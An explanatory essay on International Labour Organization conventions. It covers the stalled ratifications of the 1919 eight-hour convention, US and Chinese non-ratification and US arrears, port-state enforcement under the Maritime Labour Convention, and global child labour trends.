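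Without Britain's ratification, the French and Austrian conditions could not be met, and in practice neither could the German one. Ratifications by Greece, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia did not help, because the conditions named particular competitors instead of requiring a certain share of world output.

If Britain had ratified, France would have been waiting only for Germany, and Germany only for France, provided that Germany did not also insist on Italy's ratification. Both ratifications would then have taken effect at once if each country accepted the other's conditional ratification as sufficient. But if each required the other's ratification to be in force first, neither would ever have taken effect, even though both governments had agreed to the convention. Governments can avoid this deadlock by ratifying on the same day or stating that conditional ratifications count.

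Italy could have stalled the chain of conditional ratifications even if Britain had ratified. It had ratified conditionally, but in June 1926 it authorized employers to add an hour to the working day, and in January 1927 it restricted this to exceptional cases. If Germany counted Italy among the chief industrial states, an Italian refusal would have kept Germany out. France would then have stayed out too, although its condition did not mention Italy.

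French politicians also attached a condition to put pressure on Germany, as well as to protect France against it. A Belgian Chamber of Representatives paper quotes a French deputy, Chabrun, as saying that France already applied the convention. At that stage the French bill named only Germany, and it was meant to give German unions an argument to use against their employers and government. However, France remained free to change its own law while it waited.

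### Britain asks for a new convention

Several MPs argued in 1927 that British ratification would bring in the rest of western Europe. Steel-Maitland warned that the other governments were less ready than these MPs assumed. Germany's bill, for example, did not meet the convention's rule on overtime pay. He also quoted the French labour minister as saying France had no intention of changing its law in a way that raised costs. Shaw later disputed this account, saying the French minister had promised to change the law once the convention was ratified.

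In February 1928 the British government asked the ILO to revise the convention. According to Hansard (1928), it argued that a law carrying out the convention would override any conflicting agreement, and that a British judge would not accept weekly Sunday trains as a temporary exception. The government had also concluded that the London agreement went beyond interpreting the convention and in effect revised it. Ratifying the original text would therefore not give Britain the flexibility agreed in London.

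Shaw blamed the National Confederation of Employers' Organisations. He said that it had published a paper against the convention after the London meeting, that the government had then changed its position, and that cotton employers had then demanded a 52¼-hour week. This sequence fits his charge but does not prove it, since the government had already raised the railway problem in 1921.

The ILO's Governing Body rejected the British request by 12 votes to 11 in May 1928, with six workers' and six government representatives in the majority (Evening Post, *Britain Seeks Revision*, 1928). Britain was still seeking a revision in January 1929 (Hansard, 1929). Bondfield, who had pressed the Conservatives to ratify, later became Minister of Labour herself. She told Steel-Maitland that there had been no further negotiation on the definition of working hours since his meeting in London (Hansard, 1931).

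Britain's behaviour fits the assurance game only in part. Steel-Maitland asked for confidence that other countries would interpret and enforce the convention as Britain did. He obtained a common interpretation in London, but Britain still did not ratify. MPs claimed that more than 90 per cent of its workers, or of its main manufacturing trades, already had a 48-hour week or less. The average working week was therefore a smaller obstacle than losing flexibility over Sunday work and overtime, and the freedom to lengthen hours later.

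### The ratification record

By 2013, 52 states had ratified the convention. The British government's list of parties to the International Labour Organization's *Convention concerning Limiting hours of work in industrial undertakings* (1919) includes India and Canada but not Germany, Japan, Brazil, Australia or Indonesia. Neither Britain nor the United States, which hosted the conference although it was not an ILO member, has ratified. France, Italy and Austria ratified conditionally, and the list does not show whether their conditions still apply, so the count may overstate how many states are bound. New Zealand ratified in 1938 and withdrew in 1990, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention, 1919*.

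In 1935, with unemployment high, the ILO's conference adopted a convention in favour of a forty-hour week without a fall in living standards. About fifteen countries ratified it, far fewer than ratified the 1919 convention. Australia's government delegate had voted for it, but Hansard's *Motion of Censure* (1936) records the opposition attacking the government for doing nothing to promote it.

### How hours fell without ratification

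Much of the move to a 48-hour week came before any state had ratified the convention. Barnes recalled that Czechoslovakia and, he believed, Germany had adopted the eight-hour day by the time he went to Washington. Britain had a normal 48-hour week by 1921 and never ratified the convention. The convention cannot have caused changes that preceded it, although the prospect of a common standard may have made some governments less afraid to shorten hours.

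Britain is the best evidence for the unions' role, since most workers there gained shorter hours through agreements with employers. But unions could lose what they had won by agreement when their bargaining position weakened. One or two West Riding employers still worked people 55½ hours a week in 1927, and no law prevented the others from returning to those hours.

National law gave firmer protection in countries such as France and Czechoslovakia, but governments could also use the law to lengthen hours. Italy did so in 1926, and that year Britain passed an act allowing coal miners to work an extra hour a day.

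Higher productivity made it easier to shorten working hours. Supporters of the convention said that employers had predicted ruin before every earlier reduction and that British industry had prospered anyway. That prosperity is evidence that shorter hours need not ruin an industry, but not that shorter hours caused it. Productivity usually rises gradually, so it does not explain well why several countries adopted the eight-hour day within about two years of the war. Union strength and governments' fear of revolution fit that timing better.

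India offers the strongest evidence that the convention itself changed hours. Its delegates had been unenthusiastic in Washington, yet India then cut its factory week from 72 hours to 60, as Bondfield told the Commons, even though competition remained a danger. Another Labour MP, Thomas Johnston, pointed out that if Japan did not reduce its hours too, a Japanese firm could buy Indian cotton, work its employees longer and undercut Indian mills in their own market. There is little sign of a similar effect in Britain. Shaw claimed that Britain had never changed its law to ratify an ILO convention.

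The 48-hour limit has since spread well beyond the states that ratified. The ILO's 2018 survey of its working-time standards found that most countries had a legal weekly limit of 48 hours or less. But an ILO report published in early 2023 estimated that over a third of the world's workers work more than 48 hours a week. Convention No. 1 covers only employees in industry, so even if every state had ratified and enforced it, farmers, shop workers and the self-employed could still have worked longer.

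## Why the United States and China leave many conventions unratified

The United States has ratified 14 of the ILO's more than 190 conventions. China had ratified 28 by August 2022, according to the ILO (2022). These totals are a poor guide to either country's commitment, because half of the American ratifications concern work at sea and half of China's come from the government that the Communists overthrew in 1949. The ten conventions that the ILO calls fundamental allow a better comparison. The table gives the year of each ratification, with China's position as of August 2022.

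| Fundamental convention | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| No. 29, forced labour | No | 2022 |
| No. 87, freedom of association | No | No |
| No. 98, collective bargaining | No | No |
| No. 100, equal pay | No | 1990 |
| No. 105, abolition of forced labour | 1991 | 2022 |
| No. 111, discrimination | No | 2006 |
| No. 138, minimum age | No | 1999 |
| No. 155, safety and health | No | 2007 |
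| No. 182, worst forms of child labour | 1999 | 2002 |
| No. 187, framework for safety and health | No | No |

Neither the United States nor China has ratified the two ILO conventions on union rights. The United States wants to keep its labour law as it is, and China wants to keep a single union federation under the Communist Party.

### The American rule against changing the law

The United States joined the ILO only in 1934. The ILO's constitution was part of the Treaty of Versailles, which the Senate had refused to approve. President Franklin Roosevelt brought the country in through a joint resolution of Congress, which needs only a simple majority in each house. A convention normally goes to the Senate as a treaty and needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block it when all 100 are present.

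In 1919 the American delegates could fairly say that most labour law belonged to the states. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld a federal law on wages, hours and child labour, and Congress has since had wide power over private employment. Successive administrations have still treated the states' labour laws as a reason not to ratify conventions.

The United States Council for International Business (USCIB), which represents American employers at the ILO, describes the current policy in *U.S. Ratification of ILO Core Labor Standards* (2007). After the country rejoined the ILO in 1980, government officials, the union federation AFL-CIO and USCIB agreed on ground rules, which the Senate included in a resolution in 1988. The resolution disclaims any intention to change state law through ratification and leaves conflicts with federal law to the normal legislative process, so Congress could amend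 a federal law first and ratify afterwards. USCIB describes a stricter rule, under which no convention goes to the Senate if ratification would require changing federal or state law.

A panel of lawyers from the government, the AFL-CIO and USCIB checks each convention for conflicts. It decides by consensus, so the employers' lawyer can hold up a convention by disagreeing. Some of the conflicts it has found are fairly narrow:

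- **Forced labour (No. 29).** The convention limits private profit from prison labour, while American states were hiring companies to run their prisons. The panel suspended its review and has not resumed it.
- **Minimum age (No. 138).** After two years of study, the panel concluded in 1991 that American law met the convention in many respects. But federal law exempted some kinds of youth employment, and state laws varied widely.
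- **Equal pay (No. 100).** The convention requires equal pay for work of equal value, whereas American law requires it for substantially equal work. Under the convention, a hospital might have to compare nurses' pay with electricians'.

The panel has never reviewed the two conventions on union rights, because USCIB and others thought the changes required by ratification were too drastic. USCIB's list of changes comes from a 1984 study for the Labor Policy Association, an employers' group. According to the study, the United States would have to extend union rights to supervisors and independent contractors, stop employers from campaigning against unions, and relax many limits on strikes. Because these estimates come from an opponent, an independent review might find fewer conflicts. But the International Court of Justice's 2026 opinion gives some support to the employers' concern about strikes.

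### China's single union federation

Chinese law recognizes one national union body, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party leads. Workers need approval from the union organization above them to form a union. Convention No. 87 gives workers the right to form and join organizations of their own choosing without prior authorization, so China could not comply without ending the federation's monopoly. When China ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights in 2001, it declared that it would apply the treaty's clause on union rights in line with Chinese trade union law.

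The forced labour conventions did not threaten the federation. China's legislature approved them on 20 April 2022, a month before a visit by the UN human rights chief, Michelle Bachelet (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *China ratifies two ILO conventions on forced labour*, 2022). In a draft investment agreement of 2020, China had promised the European Union that it would work towards ratifying them. The timing suggests that foreign criticism had some influence. The state broadcaster, CGTN (2022), presented the ratifications as evidence that the government had always opposed forced labour.

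Much of the criticism concerned Xinjiang, where unions and researchers accuse the authorities of forcing Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities to work. In comments published in February 2022, the ILO's Committee of Experts expressed deep concern about official policies there and asked for changes and more information. The committee was applying conventions on discrimination and employment policy, which China had already ratified. China replied that the accusations were false, that people took jobs voluntarily, and that its training centres fought extremism and poverty. The forced labour conventions took effect for China in August 2023, so the committee can now examine the accusations under them too.

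Foreign competition is not the main reason either government leaves conventions unratified. If China ratified Convention No. 87, the American rule on state and federal law would still apply, and American ratification would not make China's Communist Party more willing to accept independent unions. Simultaneous or conditional ratification, which might have helped with the eight-hour convention in the 1920s, would therefore do little to change either country's position.

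### American membership and money

The United States left the ILO in November 1977, two years after giving notice. It objected to delegates from communist countries who were not independent of their governments, and accused the ILO of applying human rights selectively, condemning countries without due process, and taking up political disputes outside its field. The United States had been paying a quarter of the ILO's budget, so the ILO had to cut staff and programmes. The United States returned in February 1980.

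This time the United States has stopped paying its dues but has not left the ILO. *The U.S. Drops the Ball at the ILO* (Schaefer, 2026) recounts that President Donald Trump began his second term by ordering a review of American membership and funding of all international organizations. By the end of May 2026 the United States owed the ILO 257 million Swiss francs (about $328 million) for 2024 to 2026, according to Reuters' *UN labour agency freezes US official's appointment over unpaid dues* (2026). Its share of the ILO's budget is 22 per cent. The ILO responded by withdrawing the appointment of an American official, Sheng Li, as deputy director-general. In late September the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration's Abandonment of the ILO Harms Workers* (2026) still put the debt at roughly $300 million.

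ILO members owed 467 million francs in unpaid contributions on 24 April, half of it owed by the United States and the rest by other countries, according to Fakti.bg's *Some staff of the International Labor Organization are being cut*. Hindustan Times' *UN agency blocks Trump official's appointment over US arrears* (2026) reports draft plans to cut about 120 of the ILO's 3,454 posts by 2029, and perhaps several hundred more.

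The United States still takes part in the ILO and voted against Convention No. 193, on platform work, at the 2026 conference. Under Article 13 of the ILO constitution, a member normally loses its vote once its arrears reach two full years' contributions, and the United States is close to that limit. In September 2026, ten American trade associations asked the administration to resume funding the ILO (Singsit, 2026, *US trade associations urge Trump to restore ILO funding*). An employer can oppose ratifying a convention at home and still value the ILO's work in the countries where its suppliers operate.

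### Why other states ratify

Chau and Kanbur (2001), in *The Adoption of International Labor Standards Conventions*, start from the labour standard that a country would choose if there were no convention. If a convention asks for more, the country pays a cost for falling short, and this cost rises once it has ratified. With β as the country's own preferred standard, ŝ as the convention's standard and θ as the weight of the cost, the country chooses

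standard = (β + θŝ) / (1 + θ)

Suppose a country would choose a standard of 6 by itself and the convention requires 10. If θ is 0.25 for countries that have not ratified and 1 for those that have, the country chooses 6.8 without ratifying and 8 after ratifying. In Chau and Kanbur's model, ratifying makes this country 2.4 units worse off, so it will ratify only if other benefits, such as technical help, are worth more than that. A country that would choose 9 by itself loses only 0.15, and one that already meets the standard loses nothing. The American rule in effect allows ratification only when the country already meets the standard.

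Chau and Kanbur argue that if falling short of a convention had no worse consequences for countries that had ratified it, ratifications would follow no systematic pattern. In their study of 97 countries' ratifications of four core conventions between 1950 and 1992, legal traditions predicted ratification, but income, openness to trade, education and political rights did not. Countries with Scandinavian legal systems were more likely to ratify, and those with socialist ones less likely. For the conventions on collective bargaining and the abolition of forced labour, countries also became more likely to ratify as more of their peers did. Chau and Kanbur conclude that ratification is a real commitment and that countries which ratify probably have higher standards. Their conclusion assumes that the other benefits of ratifying are unrelated to a country's labour standards. If governments ratify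 to please donors or neighbours, ratifications could follow a pattern without improving working conditions.

A country may follow others in ratifying a convention because it competes with them or because it cares about their opinion. In the 1920s these motives were hard to separate, since Britain's main competitors in Europe were also its social peers. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi (2014), in *Why do states commit to international labor standards?*, tried to separate them using data on 187 countries and seven core conventions from 1948 to 2009. They distinguished trade competitors, which sell similar exports, from peers, whose governments have frequent opportunities to influence one another, and found strong evidence that states follow both groups. An earlier version, *Why do states commit to international labour standards?* (2011), had found a stronger effect for peers, so it is less certain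 which effect is larger than that both exist.

The appendices to *Why do states commit to international labor standards?* include a second measure of competition, based on exports in 17 sectors. With this measure, competitors' ratifications still mattered for six of the seven conventions, but not for the one on minimum age. This result fits poorly with the founders' argument, because Lloyd George had worried most about competition from child labour.

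Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi also list countries that ratified when almost none of their competitors or peers had, such as Britain, Norway and Sweden, which ratified Convention No. 87 in 1949. At least a few governments were therefore willing to act without waiting. But some countries had to be first, so early ratification does not prove that a government would have ignored its competitors later.

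### What the missing ratifications cost

A country can meet a standard without ratifying it. In 1998 American officials sent the Senate Convention No. 111, on discrimination, under a policy that excludes conventions requiring changes in the law, so they evidently think American law already meets it. The Senate has not approved the convention. Myanmar ratified the forced labour convention and then broke it for decades. China has not ratified Convention No. 87 and does not give workers the free choice of union that it requires.

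The American position on union rights is more disputed. Congressional Research Service (2015) writes that the United States has incorporated key ILO principles into many of its laws. But *The American Dream, on a Watchlist* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that an international union confederation rated the country 4 on its index, for "systematic violations of rights", the worst American rating since the index began. The confederation campaigns for unions, but it bases the index on ILO conventions and case law, including texts that the United States has never accepted.

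When a country meets a standard without ratifying the convention, its workers may lose little at first, but its government can later lower the standard without breaking a promise to other countries. Unions also have fewer ways to challenge the government at the ILO. The AFT (2026), an American teachers' union, wants two larger union bodies to allege that the United States is breaking Convention No. 182, on the worst forms of child labour. They can use the ILO's representation procedure because the United States has ratified that convention, but they could not use it for the overlapping minimum age convention, which the United States has not ratified.

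Leaving conventions unratified also makes it harder for the United States to promote labour standards abroad. It includes labour principles in its trade agreements but has never included an ILO convention, partly because some members of Congress feared that this would expose American laws to challenge. In 2007, the United States had ratified two of the eight core conventions of the time, while Peru had ratified all eight and Colombia and Panama seven each. Those countries could reasonably ask why they should accept international supervision that the United States avoided.

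The gap between competitors can also widen when only some countries ratify a convention. In a 1925 Commons debate quoted in the earlier version of Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi's paper, the Conservative MP Guy Kindersley argued that the ILO had increased the differences between countries because some ratified its conventions and others did not. This is true only if ratifying raises a country's costs, which it does not do if the country already met the standard or changes nothing after ratifying.

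### Whether standards can spread without the largest economies

Many countries have ratified conventions without waiting for the United States or China. Most ILO members have ratified Convention No. 87, although neither country has. By July 2023, 176 countries had ratified the minimum age convention but the United States had not, according to *Minimum Age Convention, 1973*, a copy of a Wikipedia entry. Mind's *ILO welcomes momentum in ratifying conventions* reports that ILO experts pointed to new ratifications of core conventions by Bangladesh and Qatar in February 2026, after the United States had cut its support.

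A count of countries overstates how many people the conventions cover. China, India and the United States have not ratified Convention No. 87, and together they have nearly two fifths of the world's population. Chau and Kanbur counted countries, not their populations or exports, so the peer effects they found do not show whether a very large country's failure to ratify matters more than a small one's.

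For a poor country that exports clothes, China's failure to ratify conventions is probably more serious than America's. A Bangladeshi shirt factory competes with Chinese factories for American customers but hardly at all with American factories. China's failure to ratify matters most for standards that raise costs, such as shorter hours, and less for union rights if suppressing them brings no competitive advantage.

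A large importer can also support a standard without ratifying the convention behind it. The United States has not ratified Convention No. 29, but it bans imports made with forced labour, and since June 2022 it has presumed that all goods from Xinjiang fall under the ban unless the importer proves otherwise. An exporter that wants access to the American market has a reason to avoid forced labour even if neither government has ratified the convention. Port states have a similar power in shipping, where they can inspect ships from countries that have not ratified the relevant convention. But the United States alone decides which countries to investigate and can relax the ban at will, so other governments cannot rely on the ban as they could on a treaty.

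## The Maritime Labour Convention and inspection in port

A shipowner can escape a country's labour law by registering the ship somewhere else, while a factory owner would have to move the factory. The law of the flag state, the country that registers a ship, governs the crew's contracts and living conditions wherever the ship sails. An owner in Athens can put a ship under the Liberian flag, hire a crew in Manila and carry ore from Brazil to China. If Liberia's rules become too expensive, the owner can move the ship to another register and keep the same route and customers.

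### Flags of convenience

A ship flies a flag of convenience when its owner has no real link with the country that registers it. Open registries accept such ships and earn fees from them, so they have a reason to compete for owners. In January 2025 Liberia had 17.4 per cent of the world fleet's carrying capacity, Panama 15.2 per cent and the Marshall Islands 12.5 per cent, according to Voronoi's *The Maritime Giants*. *Maritime and other transport*, from the UN trade agency UNCTAD, shows that these were still the three largest registers at the start of 2026, while the largest owners were in Greece, China and Japan. To Vima reports that Greek owners controlled 5,124 ships in January 2025 and registered only 562 of them in Greece.

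An open registry is not necessarily lax. The Paris MoU is a group of European and Canadian maritime authorities that inspect foreign ships in their ports, a practice known as port state control. According to its *Port State Control* (2026), the share of inspections between 2023 and 2025 that ended in detention was 3.2 per cent for the Marshall Islands, 4.4 per cent for Liberia and 5.9 per cent for Panama, all open registries. The rate was 1.3 per cent for Norway and 32 per cent for Cameroon. These figures include detentions for faults of every kind, including poor fire safety and pollution.

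### A threshold of states and tonnage

According to Naftika Chronika, the ILO's conference adopted the Maritime Labour Convention in February 2006 to bring together more than 65 older ILO instruments. Under an article reproduced by i-law, it would take effect a year after at least 30 states, together holding at least 33 per cent of the world's gross tonnage, had ratified it. This meant neither 30 states with small fleets nor a few large registries could bring it into force alone. The 1919 hours convention had needed only two ratifications.

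The large registries ratified early, Liberia in 2006, the Marshall Islands in 2007 and Panama in 2009. Reaching the required thirty ratifications took until August 2012, when Russia and the Philippines joined, and the convention took effect on 20 August 2013. China ratified in 2015, according to the *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* from the Tokyo MOU, the Asia-Pacific counterpart to the Paris group. Cargo Insights now counts 112 ratifications, covering 96.6 per cent of the world fleet.

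### From the certificate to detention

Under the ILO's *Maritime Labour Convention, 2006, as amended* (2019), the flag state first inspects each ship of 500 gross tons or more that sails internationally and issues a maritime labour certificate. The certificate lasts up to five years, with another inspection about halfway through. It comes with a two-part declaration of compliance, in which the flag state lists its rules on matters such as wages, rest and food, and the owner then describes how the ship will follow them. Many flag states leave the inspections to private classification societies, which the shipowners pay.

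When the ship calls at a foreign port, an inspector can go on board and ask for both documents. If they are in order, the inspector normally has to accept them and stop there. The inspector may look further in four situations:

- The documents are missing, invalid or false.
- There are clear grounds to believe that conditions on board break the convention.
- There are reasonable grounds to believe that the ship changed its flag to avoid the convention.
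- Somebody has complained about specific conditions on board.

If the inspector finds in the fuller inspection a clear danger to the crew's health or safety, or a serious or repeated breach of their rights, the inspector must keep the ship in port until the owner has fixed the problem or the inspector has accepted a plan to fix it. Port states must try to avoid holding ships unduly, and an owner whose ship is unduly held can claim compensation.

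Seafarers can complain to an inspector on shore, who must keep their names confidential. The inspector first tries to settle the matter on board. If that fails, the port state asks the flag state for a plan to correct the problem. If the complaint remains unresolved, the port state reports it to the ILO. A seafarer who complains may still worry about getting the next contract, since a captain can often guess who spoke to the inspector.

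The convention requires owners to pay agreed wages at least monthly, but it sets no binding minimum wage and only recommends one for able seafarers. Owners can therefore still lawfully save money by hiring crews from poorer countries.

### No more favourable treatment

Article V(7), which Shiferaw (2021) quotes, forbids ratifying states from treating ships from non-ratifying states better than ships from ratifying ones. Without this rule, the convention would have given shipowners a reason to register their ships in states that had not ratified.

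Suppose an owner has a crew of 20 and holds back $300 a month of each seafarer's agreed pay, under a flag whose officials never check. The owner saves $72,000 a year. If a port inspector finds out, the ship loses five days at $15,000 a day, and the owner has to hand over the missing wages. A detention then costs $147,000. Underpaying is profitable if

yearly saving > chance of detention in a year × cost of a detention

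The amounts are invented. Suppose also that each inspection has a 30 per cent chance of ending in detention.

| Inspections of ships under this flag | Chance of detention in a year | Expected cost | Owner's gain from underpaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the flag state has not ratified | 0 | $0 | $72,000 |
| One a year | 30% | $44,100 | $27,900 |
| Two a year | 51% | $74,970 | −$2,970 |

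Under the rule of no more favourable treatment, a registry that refuses to ratify can no longer offer its customers freedom from inspection, at least in the ports of states that have ratified. Its ships also have no maritime labour certificate to show, which makes a fuller inspection more likely. In the 1920s France and Germany each waited for the other to ratify the eight-hour convention, but a port state that ratified the maritime convention could apply its standards to ships from Panama or Liberia whether or not those countries had joined.

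Vanuatu had not ratified the Convention by the end of 2025. Ships under its flag went through 109 inspections in Paris MoU ports that year, and 13 ended in detention, nearly three times the average rate. The United States has not ratified it either, but its Coast Guard offers American ships a voluntary inspection and a statement of compliance to show in foreign ports.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 30 per cent, which is about the rate for ships from Cameroon with faults of any kind. If underpayment is hard to detect and the chance is only 5 per cent per inspection, an owner inspected twice a year still gains about $58,000.

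A flag's record also affects how often inspectors come. The Paris MoU treats a detention rate of 7 per cent as its yardstick and puts a flag on its White List if detentions over three years stay below

N × 0.07 − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

where N is the number of inspections. Panama had 5,731 inspections, which gives a limit of 369 detentions, and it had 338. Ships under White List flags can qualify as low-risk and may go two or three years between inspections, while high-risk ships can expect one about every six months. A careful owner therefore loses time by sharing a flag with careless ones, and registries have some reason to compete for a good record as well as for low costs. Panama has been removing ships that carry sanctioned oil and setting age limits, and its fleet shrank by 1.9 per cent, according to Lloyd's List. American pressure over Iranian oil probably mattered too.

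### What the inspectors find

The Paris MOU carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025. The Tokyo MOU carried out 35,546 and inspected about 66 per cent of the ships that visited its region. Both record each fault as a deficiency, and the table shows the number of deficiencies that concern labour and living conditions.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris MoU, labour deficiencies | 9,580 | 10,675 | 10,734 |
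| Per 100 inspections | 57 | 65 | 65 |
| Tokyo MOU, labour deficiencies | 7,246 | 8,193 | 9,108 |
| Per 100 inspections | 23 | 26 | 26 |
| Paris MoU, detentions for any fault | 3.86% | 4.03% | 4.18% |
| Tokyo MOU, detentions for any fault | 4.32% | 3.71% | 3.53% |

Only 11 per cent of the labour deficiencies found in Paris MoU ports in 2025 concerned conditions of employment, such as contracts, wages and hours of rest. Nearly half concerned health protection, medical care and welfare. In Tokyo MoU ports, conditions of employment accounted for 4 per cent. From September to November 2024, both groups gave special attention to wages and employment agreements. The Paris MoU checked 3,863 ships, detained 30 of them (0.78 per cent) over these matters, and concluded that compliance was good.

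Most owners probably do pay their crews, but an inspector can't easily identify those who don't. An inspector can see a broken toilet or an empty medicine chest in a few minutes, whereas a false wage account looks much like a true one. The World Maritime University's *A Culture of Adjustment* (2020) found that crews commonly altered their records of work and rest to satisfy inspectors. Inspectors of match factories had a simpler job because they could test for white phosphorus.

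Port states also differ widely in strictness. In 2025 China detained ships in 7 per cent of its inspections and Viet Nam in 0.1 per cent, or 3 of 3,076, by the Tokyo MOU's count. Singapore had the highest rate, 8.5 per cent, but inspected only 3 per cent of the ships that called there. Some of this variation must come from how each authority chooses which ships to inspect (nearly nine in ten of those Singapore inspected were high-risk). Even so, an owner who can choose routes can probably lower the risk of detention considerably. Sharing inspection results within a region reduces this problem, because authorities at the next port can see a ship's bad record.

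We cannot tell from these figures whether seafarers live and work better than they did before 2013. Inspectors pick the ships they suspect, so faults per inspection can rise because inspectors have become better at picking. In an assessment by Lloyd's List, David Hammond of the charity Human Rights at Sea says the convention now informs contracts, mediation and litigation. This is good evidence that people use it, but being able to cite it in court may do little for seafarers who cannot afford a lawsuit.

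### Abandoned crews

The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) counted 6,223 abandoned seafarers on 410 ships in 2025. Both figures were records, with seafarers up 32 per cent in a year and ships up 31 per cent. Under the convention, seafarers are abandoned if the owner fails to pay for their journey home, leaves them without food and other necessities, or cuts ties with them, which includes leaving wages unpaid for two months.

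The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, runs a database of these cases with the ILO. It also lists 410 for 2025, but the federation reported 400 of them, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Nothing short of a disgrace more than 6000 seafarers abandoned in 2025*. The two totals are therefore largely the same count, and some of the increase may come from more crews knowing where to ask for help. Still, the number of ships has set a record six years in a row, and the federation's count probably misses crews who never contact it.

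Indians were the largest group, with 1,125 abandoned, and India announced at the end of the year that it would blacklist ships with a record of repeated abandonment. Of the abandoned ships, 337, or 82 per cent, flew flags of convenience, according to India Shipping News' *More than 6,000 seafarers were left stranded in 2025 without pay*. By comparison, the ten largest open registries have about 55 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a share of ships and the second a share of tonnage, and because the unions draw up their own list of flags of convenience.

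Port inspection can do little to deter abandonment, because detention works only on an owner who wants the ship back. If the ship is worth less than its debts, the owner loses nothing more when an inspector detains it, and a large repair bill may even be why the owner abandons it.

Insurance is better suited to abandonment. A 2014 amendment, in force since 2017, requires ships to carry financial security that pays for abandoned seafarers' food, their journey home and up to four months of unpaid wages. Abandoned crews were owed $25.8 million in 2025, and the International Transport Workers' Federation recovered $16.5 million, according to Crew Mirror's *Global Seafarer Abandonment Soars to Over 6,200 in 2025, ITF Report*. The amount owed averages about $4,100 per seafarer, or $63,000 per ship, a small sum for a marine insurer. The harder cases are ships with lapsed or fake insurance and an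 owner nobody can trace. The unions want flag states to record the real owner's name and contact details before registering a ship.

### The crew-change crisis and the amendments

In 2020 governments closed their borders against Covid-19, and many refused to let ships' crews land, fly home or be replaced. The convention gives seafarers the right to go home at the end of their contracts and in effect limits their time on board to less than twelve months. By the end of that year, the IMO estimated that about 400,000 seafarers were still at sea after their contracts had ended. The ILO's Committee of Experts concluded in December 2020 that governments had failed to comply with the convention, and the problem continued through much of 2021.

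This time the port states were breaking the rules themselves. An inspector could detain a ship because its crew had been on board for fourteen months, but could not provide the visas and flights they needed to leave. The convention gives port states power over shipowners, but no one has similar power over port states, so a government that kept seafarers out faced little more than criticism from the ILO.

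The ILO can change the convention's detailed rules fairly easily. Once the conference approves an amendment to them, it takes effect unless more than 40 per cent of the ratifying states, representing at least 40 per cent of the tonnage, object within a set period, usually two years. The labour commission of 1919 rejected a similar British plan for whole conventions. Governments have accepted a version of that plan for seafarers, although a single state can still opt out of an amendment by objecting in time.

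The 2022 amendments require states to let seafarers ashore promptly for urgent medical care. They also cover internet access on board and protective equipment that fits. The amendments took effect in December 2024, but Britain planned not to implement the part on recruitment until spring 2026, according to its guidance note *MGN 706 (M) Maritime Labour Convention 2006 implementation of the 2022 amendments*.

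The conference approved further amendments in June 2025, which are expected to take effect on 23 December 2027, according to TSO's *Compendium of Maritime Labour Instruments* (2026). They recognize seafarers as key workers, which means governments should let them travel to and from their ships in an emergency. IHRB's *Will new amendments to the 2025 Maritime Labour Convention advance seafarer rights?* reports that the amendments also forbid discrimination by flag when seafarers need to get home, but calls the lack of stronger prohibitions a major missed opportunity. We probably won't know whether governments respect the new status until there is another pandemic.

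### Ships that avoid inspection

Some owners respond to a detention by changing the ship's flag again. In 2025 the Tokyo MOU listed 52 ships that inspectors had detained at least three times within twelve months, and 20 of them appeared under more than one flag. One flew the flags of Belize, Panama and Tanzania in turn. Inspectors can still track these ships because a ship's IMO number stays the same when its name or flag changes. The Paris MOU can also ban a ship from its ports, usually after repeated detentions. It did so 19 times in 2025, up from 15 in 2024.

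Other ships claim to belong to a register that does not exist. The Tokyo group's inspectors boarded ships claiming registration in Sint Maarten 32 times in 2025, although the IMO had announced in May that Sint Maarten has no international register. The crew of such a ship has no flag state to complain to, and the ship's certificates are invalid.

The shadow fleet, made up mostly of older tankers with obscure owners that carry oil from countries under sanctions, such as Russia and Iran, is even harder to reach. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships can avoid its inspections by passing through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port. The Paris and Tokyo groups cooperate closely and run joint inspection campaigns, but the link between their databases is temporarily suspended. The Tokyo group's database is in Moscow. Russia is still a member of that group but has been suspended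 from the Paris group since May 2022.

The threat of detention or a ban depends on the owner's need for the port. A container line that serves Rotterdam cannot do without it, but a tanker carrying Russian oil from the Baltic to a buyer in Asia can pass Denmark without stopping, so Danish inspectors get no chance to check when the crew were last paid.

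## Child labour and whether conventions change conditions

Most working children are very hard for inspectors to reach because they work on small farms, usually for their own parents. Yet child labour is the subject on which ILO members have come closest to full agreement, so it is a good test of whether conventions change working conditions or only the law.

### Fewer children at work

The ILO and UNICEF, the UN agency for children, estimate how many children aged 5 to 17 are in child labour. The table uses their series from *Child Labour* (2025), and the last column gives the total minus children in hazardous work.

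| Year | Child labour (millions) | Share of all children | Hazardous work (millions) | Other child labour (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 245.5 | 16.0% | 170.5 | 75.0 |
| 2004 | 222.3 | 14.2% | 128.4 | 93.9 |
| 2008 | 215.2 | 13.6% | 115.3 | 99.9 |
| 2012 | 168.0 | 10.6% | 85.3 | 82.7 |
| 2016 | 151.6 | 9.6% | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| 2020 | 160.0 | 9.6% | 79.0 | 81.0 |
| 2024 | 137.6 | 7.8% | 54.0 | 83.6 |

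The estimates count a child's work as child labour if the child is under 12, is between 12 and 14 and works 14 or more hours a week, or is 17 or younger and does hazardous work. Hazardous work means mining, construction, certain dangerous occupations, or working 43 or more hours a week.

If the share of children in child labour had stayed at 16 per cent, the number would have been about 282 million in 2024, roughly twice the actual figure. Governments still missed their target of ending child labour by 2025, which they set in 2015 as part of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Ending it by 2030 would require progress 11 times as fast as between 2020 and 2024.

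Asia accounts for the recent decline. Between 2008 and 2024 the number of children in child labour fell by 86 million in Asia and the Pacific, more than the net worldwide fall of 78 million. In sub-Saharan Africa the number rose by about 22 million as the population grew, although the share of children in child labour fell from 25 to 22 per cent.

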